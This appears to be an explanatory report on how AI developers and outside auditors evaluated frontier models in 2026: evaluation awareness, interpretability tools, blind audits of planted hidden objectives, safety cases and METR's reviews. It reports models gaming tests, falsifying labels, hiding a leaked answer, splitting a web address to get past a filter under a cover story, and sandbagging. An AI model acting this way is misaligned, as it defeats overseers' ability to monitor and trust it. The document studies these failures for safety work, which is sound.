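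Anthropic has not published such an estimate for its own audit, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's scores.

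### Ways around the problem

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Deployment simulation is the most realistic approach, because everything up to the new model's reply comes from real use. In the ChatGPT simulations, Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of awareness of being tested about as often as in real conversations, and far less often than in traditional tests.

The results for Astra's coding tasks are harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives the last figure little weight because a mixture of other models did the original work. Astra may have noticed flaws in the simulation, or it may suspect a test more readily than other models even when the work is real. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in simulation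 and in real use, which supports the second explanation.

Realistic tests also have a drawback, because ordinary work rarely offers a strong temptation. Fewer than one in a thousand of the simulated coding tasks raised a serious flag. To see what a model does when it finds an unguarded password, or a way to cheat on an impossible problem, an evaluator has to create that situation, and the model may well treat such a convenient opportunity as suspicious.

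Another remedy is to compare models on the same test instead of relying on the absolute rate. Awareness of being tested would distort the comparison less if it affected both models equally. But Astra expresses this awareness more often than its predecessors, so some of its apparent improvement could come from recognising more tests.

If Astra's written statements are a good guide to when it recognises a test, recognition can't fully explain its low rate of falsification in the labelling task. Sol falsified data in 36% of runs. If Astra were equally inclined to do so, but behaved well in the half of runs where it recognised the test, it would have falsified labels in about 18% of runs. It did so in 0.17%. Either Astra is less inclined than Sol to falsify data in this task, or it recognises the test nearly every time and often doesn't write that down.

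Comparisons have another weakness, which researchers at Anthropic describe on the company's Alignment Science blog. When one model fails a scenario less often than another, the evaluators may not have found the version that would make the better-scoring model fail. OpenAI repeatedly revised its message-board test to bring out bad behaviour. If evaluators stop revising a test once an older model fails it, a newer model with different weaknesses may pass.

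Evaluators can also leave out the runs in which the model expressed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI excluded every simulated coding task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on those runs.

However, the runs left out may be the ones that matter most, because a task with an obvious temptation is more likely to make the model suspect a test. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 of the 54,218 tasks. It drew 39 fewer serious flags than Sol. To account for that difference, awareness would have to have prevented a serious action in about one in 130 of the 5,200 tasks, which is twelve times the rate at which Astra drew serious flags overall. This is possible if those tasks were unusually tempting, but the effect would have to be strong.

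Unstated awareness is a bigger problem, because evaluators can't correct for it by leaving out runs. Astra can solve harder problems than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it has much more control over what its reasoning contains. Anthropic's researchers also chose their main examples of bad behaviour from runs without stated awareness, but they cautioned that this was far from enough to establish how the model would behave outside the test. Evaluators have to look at a model's internal activity to find awareness it doesn't express.

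### Checks before internal use

A developer's staff use a new model before the public does, often as an agent that can change the company's code and reach its internal systems, so some alignment tests now take place before staff get access. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic described an alignment assessment it ran before deploying the model internally.

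OpenAI introduced its own check that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Astra models must pass a set of alignment tests before staff can use them. OpenAI then restricts their use for a period before making them widely available within the company as coding agents. Throughout, the monitoring system can alert people who have the power to stop the work.

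A check that delays the company's own researchers is likely to be short, so it will mainly catch common problems. If a model does something reckless once in 500 runs, a check of 300 runs will miss it about 55% of the time. Anthropic's main finding about Mythos Preview's behaviour concerned "rare, highly-capable reckless actions", which are hard to catch with a short check. Restricting use of a model gives the developer more time to notice such actions while fewer people rely on it. Anthropic also used reports from pilot users and automated monitoring as evidence in its full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview.

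Deployment simulation is well suited to decisions about internal use because the coding tasks that OpenAI reruns come from its own staff. OpenAI considers the Astra results more useful as a guide to risk inside the company than as a direct measure of the model's safety for the public, whose tasks differ from the staff's.

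## Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests miss anything that doesn't appear in a model's answers or written reasoning, such as an unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Someone with access to the model's weights and internal activity, called white-box access, can look for these things directly. Developers can do this work, known as interpretability, on their own models, but outside evaluators usually can't.

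### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with every input, while the model's weights stay the same once training ends. Concepts tend to correspond to particular combinations of many activations, called directions, and a single activation rarely means anything by itself.

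A probe measures how far an activation points in one such direction. To build a probe for test recognition, an evaluator gives the model some prompts that describe a test and similar prompts that don't, and records the activations *h*. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

*w* = mean of *h* (test) − mean of *h* (no test).

The probe's score on new text is *w* · *h*, and the evaluator compares it with typical scores from real use. This method is quick, but it finds only the concept the evaluator thought to look for. It can also pick up something else that differs between the two sets of prompts. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that one of the directions used to detect test recognition may also measure how friendly and conversational the model is.

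A feature dictionary doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction, called a feature, and each *f* gives its strength. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many features, so almost every *f* is zero for any given token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

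A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, May 2026). One model writes a short description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions can contain invented details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that recurs across many tokens than to a single striking phrase.

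These tools show what correlates with a behaviour, but not what causes it. To test for causes, researchers use steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs. They add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the concept that *v* represents, and a negative *α* suppresses it.

An evaluator can't tell from a feature's name what changing it will do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a session in which an early version of the model searched for login credentials it did not have. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search less likely, because the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also made the search less likely, because the model refused to continue.

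Most of the preparation can be reused from one model to the next, but the measurements have to be repeated. Two models trained separately can represent the same concept with quite different numbers, so a direction found in an old model has no meaning in a new one.

| Tool | What carries over | What someone has to rebuild | Time for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Prompts, list of concerns, code | The direction and the normal range of scores | Hours (estimate) |
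| Feature dictionary | Training code, prompts for finding relevant features | The dictionary and the names of its features | Days to weeks (estimate) |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training method, instructions for grading descriptions | The models that translate to and from words | Days to weeks (estimate) |
| Steering | Prompts, test scenarios, control directions | The directions and a safe strength | Within a day, if everything is ready (Anthropic) |

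The last entry comes from a 24-hour review that Anthropic held in February 2026, before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. Staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. In one, a version of the automated behavioural audit, they suppressed the internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

Tools built on one checkpoint may still work on a later one from the same training run, but researchers have to check that they do. Anthropic trained its dictionary for Mythos Preview on a version from partway through training and did much of its analysis on early versions. It cautions that the behaviours it analysed may not fully represent the final model.

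### Blind audits by people

An evaluator who finds no problems needs to know whether the tools would have detected one if it existed. One way to find out is to plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model went on to exploit others that were described only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim.

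Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found its hidden objective. Their methods included feature dictionaries, attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for short testing windows, since every team with full access succeeded within three days. But it is weak evidence that the access made the difference. If access had been irrelevant and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without full access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A fault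 that arises by accident may leave no such documents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second experiment of this kind, in which the planted behaviour was deliberate underperformance on tests. Teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were underperforming.

### Success rates of auditing tools

Blind audits with people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. They made the models from copies of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights can be downloaded, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

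The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on sample conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

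| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are supplied, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

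The three best tools didn't look inside the model. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. When the training against confession was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A feature dictionary pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering failed differently, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on these.

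In other cases a white-box tool clearly helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. In the version of this model that was easiest to audit, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, in 8 with a feature dictionary, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that another model flattered Anthropic's researchers. When that model had the weaker training against confession, the agent discovered the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by making the model write the user's next message. This worked because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

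These results are a reason to use several tools in an audit, even if some have low overall scores. Petri's transcripts lowered the agent's average success. They raised its success with models that agree with users' mistakes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts, but lowered its success with models that care strongly about animal welfare from 60 to 37 of 64. An auditor who ran the agent once with the transcripts and once without would get the benefit of both.

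According to Noqta (2026), auditing agents that used natural language autoencoders identified a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed most of the time. These figures aren't comparable with those from AuditBench, which used different models.

A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect their tools to improve with more work. Once the tools exist, such an audit fits easily into a short testing window, but it is hard to know how much confidence to place in it.

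### What the findings changed before release

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of white-box work on models it was about to release. In its 2026 system cards, it mostly uses this work to interpret behavioural results, by checking whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it represented a bad action as bad while taking it.

In April, Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of conversations. The figure depends heavily on what is counted. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unstated, while a majority of full investigations, which can contain dozens of conversations, contained at least one such turn. In real coding work, the share was 0.3% of about 2,700 turns.

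Anthropic then suppressed the signs of test recognition in an early version of the model and repeated the audit. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but it still behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. Its scores for deceiving users rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic concluded that it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The white-box work therefore supported the favourable behavioural results, with a modest allowance for the model's awareness of being tested.

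The equivalent results for Mythos 5, in June, are harder to interpret because Anthropic's three measures of test recognition agreed only weakly. The measures were probes, a natural language autoencoder and the model's own estimate, given afterwards, of how likely the situation was to be a test. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

Anthropic used steering to suppress three directions linked to test recognition. Suppressing one of them clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. But suppressing control directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, had effects of comparable or smaller size on misaligned behaviour. Part of the increase may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect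 major problems, but it relied partly on other evidence, including experience with similar models in use and realistic tests based on its staff's work.

Ability tests can also look artificial to a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports signs that the model thought it was being tested, but didn't say so, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

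White-box evidence about bad actions has mostly changed how incidents are explained. In one case, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features linked to cheating then became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed so as not to look suspicious.

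The written record alone would have left the first step in doubt. The features made it seem more likely that the model had found the answer by accident and then chosen to hide this. Clearer instructions might prevent the accident but would do less to prevent the concealment. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with such incidents in mind and found no clear cases of concealment in the final version.

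Other findings add less to what a careful reader could already see. During the June audit, Mythos 5 had instructions not to use the internet directly. After a filter rejected a web address, the model split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. Its reasoning presented this as a check of whether the network was reachable, while the autoencoder's output described a trick to get past the filter. But the trick was already visible from the fragments in the command.

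The tools are also useful during training. Anthropic ran probes on every training transcript for most of Mythos 5's post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Claude models sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Earlier monitoring of this kind, on Mythos Preview, caught a faulty exercise that asked the model to delete files but gave it no tool to delete them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Rewarding this workaround could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

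Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way, but it never trained the model to lower its probe scores. A model trained like that might learn to misbehave without triggering the probe.

Monitoring also showed that a version of Mythos 5 often internally represented that a grader would score its work, and did so more as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed this representation, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or declared that it had followed instructions. The model seems to have done these things partly because it expected to be graded. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misalignment, judged the finding no cause for concern, and did not change the training in direct response.

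None of these findings seems to have reversed a release decision. A corrected version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gave the risk of serious harm from misalignment as "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised it to "low" because of a series of incidents in hacking exercises. White-box work has so far changed how Anthropic explains and corrects bad behaviour more than how it rates the overall risk.

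*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic is more confident in some of its conclusions about that model than its methods justify. One reason it gives is that most of the evaluators are also Claude models, so they may agree because they share blind spots. The same concern applies to much of the white-box work, in which Claude models sort transcripts, grade descriptions and investigate suspicious cases.

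### Why finding nothing proves little

An evaluator can find a suspicious feature in a day and use steering to check whether it affects the model's behaviour. But showing that a model contains no such feature would take a complete account of what the model represents and how it uses those representations, which no current method provides.

The tools don't capture every concept. Anthropic often found grader awareness in Mythos 5 with the natural language autoencoder, and probes supported that result, but it couldn't find it with its feature dictionaries. Either the dictionaries had no feature for it or the researchers failed to recognise the feature. The dictionary for Mythos Preview had also missed it two months earlier. An evaluator with only a dictionary could have wrongly reported, in good faith, that the model showed no internal sign of thinking about its grader.

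Probes have a similar gap, because someone has to choose what each one detects. In one training transcript, Mythos 5 consulted a finished solution in the project's history and presented the result as its own engineering. A probe for boredom happened to flag this transcript. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unflagged by any probe.

White-box tools also depend on the inputs, since activations exist only while the model is processing something. If a model misbehaves only in long sessions on a real network, and the evaluator runs only short ones, the relevant features may never become active. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared later in monitored use. Anthropic attributed this to the behaviours being rare and to the review not testing enough long sessions. The limits on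 counting failures therefore also apply to probes. A probe can help when a run contains a warning sign without a visible failure, but someone still has to produce that run.

Defenders of these methods can reply that no safety test is complete, and that a partial one is still useful if its detection rate is known. A clean audit, like a failed ability test, then lowers the estimated chance of a hidden bad behaviour by an amount that can be calculated. For example, if an audit would catch 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers a starting chance of 10% to about 4.5%. That is a worthwhile reduction for a few days' work, and other kinds of evidence can lower the chance further. This is the best argument for using white-box audits before a release, and benchmarks like AuditBench make the calculation possible.

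The detection rate is the weak point, because in AuditBench it depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, averaged over all the tools. At the lower rate, a clean audit would reduce the 10% chance only to about 8%. Nobody knows which group a real fault in a frontier model would resemble.

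It may resemble neither. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually throughout training. A model that had learned on its own to hide something might also hide it better than one trained to do so on a few thousand examples. But some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones, since many arise without any training against confession.

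AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses, so it could never report that it had found nothing. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. To use the results as the calculation above does, evaluators would need to run the agent on models with nothing planted and see how often it raised an alarm that checking didn't rule out.

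Repeating the audit with the same tools adds little, because the agent finds some behaviours almost every time and others almost never.

Developers could measure detection rates more accurately by testing their tools on faults that arise naturally. Whenever a model misbehaves in use, they could record whether any tool they ran before release had given a warning. Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos Preview incidents does this only in part, because its researchers already knew which transcripts to examine. A fair count would include only warnings given before anyone knew about the fault. A reliable rate would require many incidents across several generations of models, which would probably take years to collect.

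## Oversight arrangements, written safety arguments and outside audits

To produce what researchers call control evidence, testers assume that a model is untrustworthy and measure how often the developer's monitoring and restrictions would detect or block harmful conduct. They can do this in weeks because they don't have to establish the model's aims first. The result holds only for the measures in place at the time, and only for models that are no better at getting past them than the attackers in the test. Developers and the UK AI Security Institute report that models are becoming harder to monitor.

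### Combining claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A safety case for an AI model can rest on claims that the model couldn't cause a given harm, that the developer would stop it from doing so, and that it wouldn't try. Developers usually combine these claims because none is certain.

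Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent for three months. It has to argue that the model won't break into another organisation's network on its own initiative during that time. The chance that it will is

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it is able and tries).

As an invented example, say that testers put these at 30%, 5% and 10%. The product is 0.15%, or about one in 670.

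| Claim | Main evidence | Time to gather it | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably can't break in | Hacking tests with strong elicitation | One to two weeks if the tests exist | Better tools, or a model that underperformed on purpose |
| The developer would probably stop it | Control evidence, checks of permissions, formal proofs for some of the software | Weeks (estimate) | A change to the company's systems, or a more capable model |
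| The model probably wouldn't try | Behavioural tests, white-box checks, the record of earlier models | Weeks for the tests, years for the record | A rare or well-hidden tendency, or a model unlike its predecessors |

The figures for ability and containment are based mostly on weeks of testing. The 5% for conduct is harder to justify from such tests, because three months of work by thousands of staff gives the model far more opportunities to misbehave than any test does, and the model may recognise the test. A developer therefore has to rely on its experience with earlier models.

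If a sceptic gives no weight to the evidence on conduct and assumes that an able model will try, the estimate rises from 0.15% to 3%. The developer of GPT-6 Astra could not claim that the model is unable either, since it took over the UK institute's hardest test network in every completed run. That would leave only containment, which has a 10% chance of failing. By the rule of three, getting back to 0.15% through containment alone would require 2,000 independent attempts to breach it, all unsuccessful. A developer could run that many in days, but the result would mean little unless the attempts were as skilled and varied as the model's own.

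The three numbers also depend on each other. A model that can break into a well-defended network is probably better than average at getting past its own restrictions. If the testers measured the 10% with weaker attackers and the right figure is 40%, the original estimate quadruples to 0.6%. Multiplying results from three separate tests, each done on whatever model was convenient, would miss this dependence.

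### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument of this kind. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. It also became more pessimistic about the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

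In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argues for eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. The hardest claim to support is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning an undetected harmful tendency that shows up across most situations.

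Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim. Experience with its earlier models and its alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and a look at how it trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". No single reason supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how strong the four are together.

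The reasons for thinking a model is safe add up well only if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers because Anthropic gives its estimates in words, that experience with earlier models puts the risk at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), and that each of the three other reasons divides the odds by three. The odds fall to 1 to 243, or about 0.4%. If the three reasons share a weakness, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, they might together divide the odds by three only once. The risk is then about 3.6%, nine times as high. Only the alignment assessment and the look at training can be done in weeks, and the experience with earlier models took years to gain.

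The claims about containment are also weaker for unknown pervasive misalignment, where they matter most. Anthropic considers a catastrophe from such misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. If the claim about conduct turned out to be wrong, the fallback, containment, would be less dependable than the rest of the argument. Anthropic lists some ways that claim could be wrong, including stronger covert abilities than it believes, sudden changes as models grow, and more awareness of being tested than it has found.

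In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, writes that he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But Anthropic wrote the argument, chose the evidence and set the ratings. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

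### What METR's reviews added

METR has reviewed parts of both Anthropic risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

The August report got two reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe theirs as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. A review like this can find a gap in the reasoning or an overconfident conclusion, but not a result that the company left out or measured badly.

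For the section on automated research, METR had much more information. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The first of these reviews appeared 67 days after the August report, and the second after 83 days. By 5 November, the July models were more than 16 weeks old, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later. METR's view that the July risk was low helps in judging whether Anthropic's own assessments can be trusted, but it came much too late to affect a decision about the July models.

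### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

The second review came out of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the most thorough outside investigation of a frontier developer on public record. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing tokens.

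METR worked entirely from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR still got more access than it expected, including the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. These dates let METR place models that were never released on the same timeline as public ones.

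The central finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, which combined scores from many benchmarks, showed an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

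METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI let them try experiments they would once have skipped because each idea took a day or two to implement. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

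The size of the estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The measurement alone can't show whether it had, since the range extends well below and well above 2. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline was the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic was relatively slow for part of that period, which could make the later increase look larger. Another eleven weeks of interviews would probably not have resolved this, though a few more generations of models might.

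Deep access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that no test of a model could have shown. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa recounts, METR found less certainty in the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement contained nothing false, but it omitted how close the company thought it might be to its own threshold.

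The public can check much less of METR's work because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose how much the redactions mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress should see the full version.

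The assessment therefore gives assurance to METR, while everyone else has to take METR's word, which is still worth more than the company's. How much more depends on METR's independence, and METR disclosed some facts that bear on this. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

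### The AI Assurance Levels

A reader who sees that an outside body has "audited" a company can't tell whether the auditor read one document or spent eleven weeks with the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its unreleased models, its security and how it makes decisions.

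The costs in the table are rough estimates that assume $8,000 per person-week. The AAL-1 estimate assumes two people working for four weeks, the AAL-2 estimate uses METR's eleven weeks (about 28 person-weeks) as a guide, and the AAL-4 estimate assumes a permanent team of six.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost (estimate) | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited, with much reliance on the company's information | $64,000 | Faults in a particular system | Anything the company leaves out, and most problems in how it is run |
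| AAL-2 | Months (estimate) | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | $220,000 per question | Risks across the company, and public claims that don't match its records | Careful deception, or records that nobody offered |
| AAL-3 | Longer than AAL-2 (estimate) | Wide enough to check most of what AAL-2 takes on trust | Between AAL-2 and AAL-4 | Problems across the full range of systems and processes | Deception in whatever the auditor still can't verify |
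| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deep enough to verify the company's claims without trusting it | $2.5 million a year | Any significant deception by the company | Dangers that the company itself doesn't know about |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early pilots to make them so.

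Even at AAL-4, an audit can establish that a company is telling the truth about its evidence, but no amount of access can make that evidence better than the science behind it. An honest company with an undetected fault in its model could therefore pass.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that someone could confirm or refute. There are no settled ways to measure that risk, and when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the model to game them. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that the wider field can develop standards instead of relying on opaque judgement.

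Her criticism is strongest against claims about what a model might do in future. An auditor can find, without a mature science of misalignment, that a classifier had a gap for eleven months, or that a private estimate was less reassuring than what the company said about it publicly. Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers many such matters, including information security and whether a company follows its own policies. Auditors could usefully check these now, while leaving open whether anyone can certify that a model has no hidden aims.

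The proposal has had some practical follow-up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that looked at misalignment risk from the agents these companies use internally. The pilot ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. It studied each company and its internal agents, as the higher levels require, rather than a single model about to be released.

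METR's later work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 on the one question it covered. It drew on internal data and compared the company's public statements with its private ones. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic could refuse requests and withdrew the check on computing power. Nobody seems to have completed an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

In October, Anthropic moved closer to continuous outside evaluation. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. A Ukrainian-language article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.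 Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

These terms are better than those for the August reviews, when Anthropic held a veto, and the November assessment, when it could redact anything non-public. They could still leave large gaps, because an outsider may need details of how the company builds its models to understand why progress has sped up. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. That comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a government that can compel the bank to answer, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

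### The auditors due by 31 December

Five other companies now have to find outside auditors. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December.

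| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
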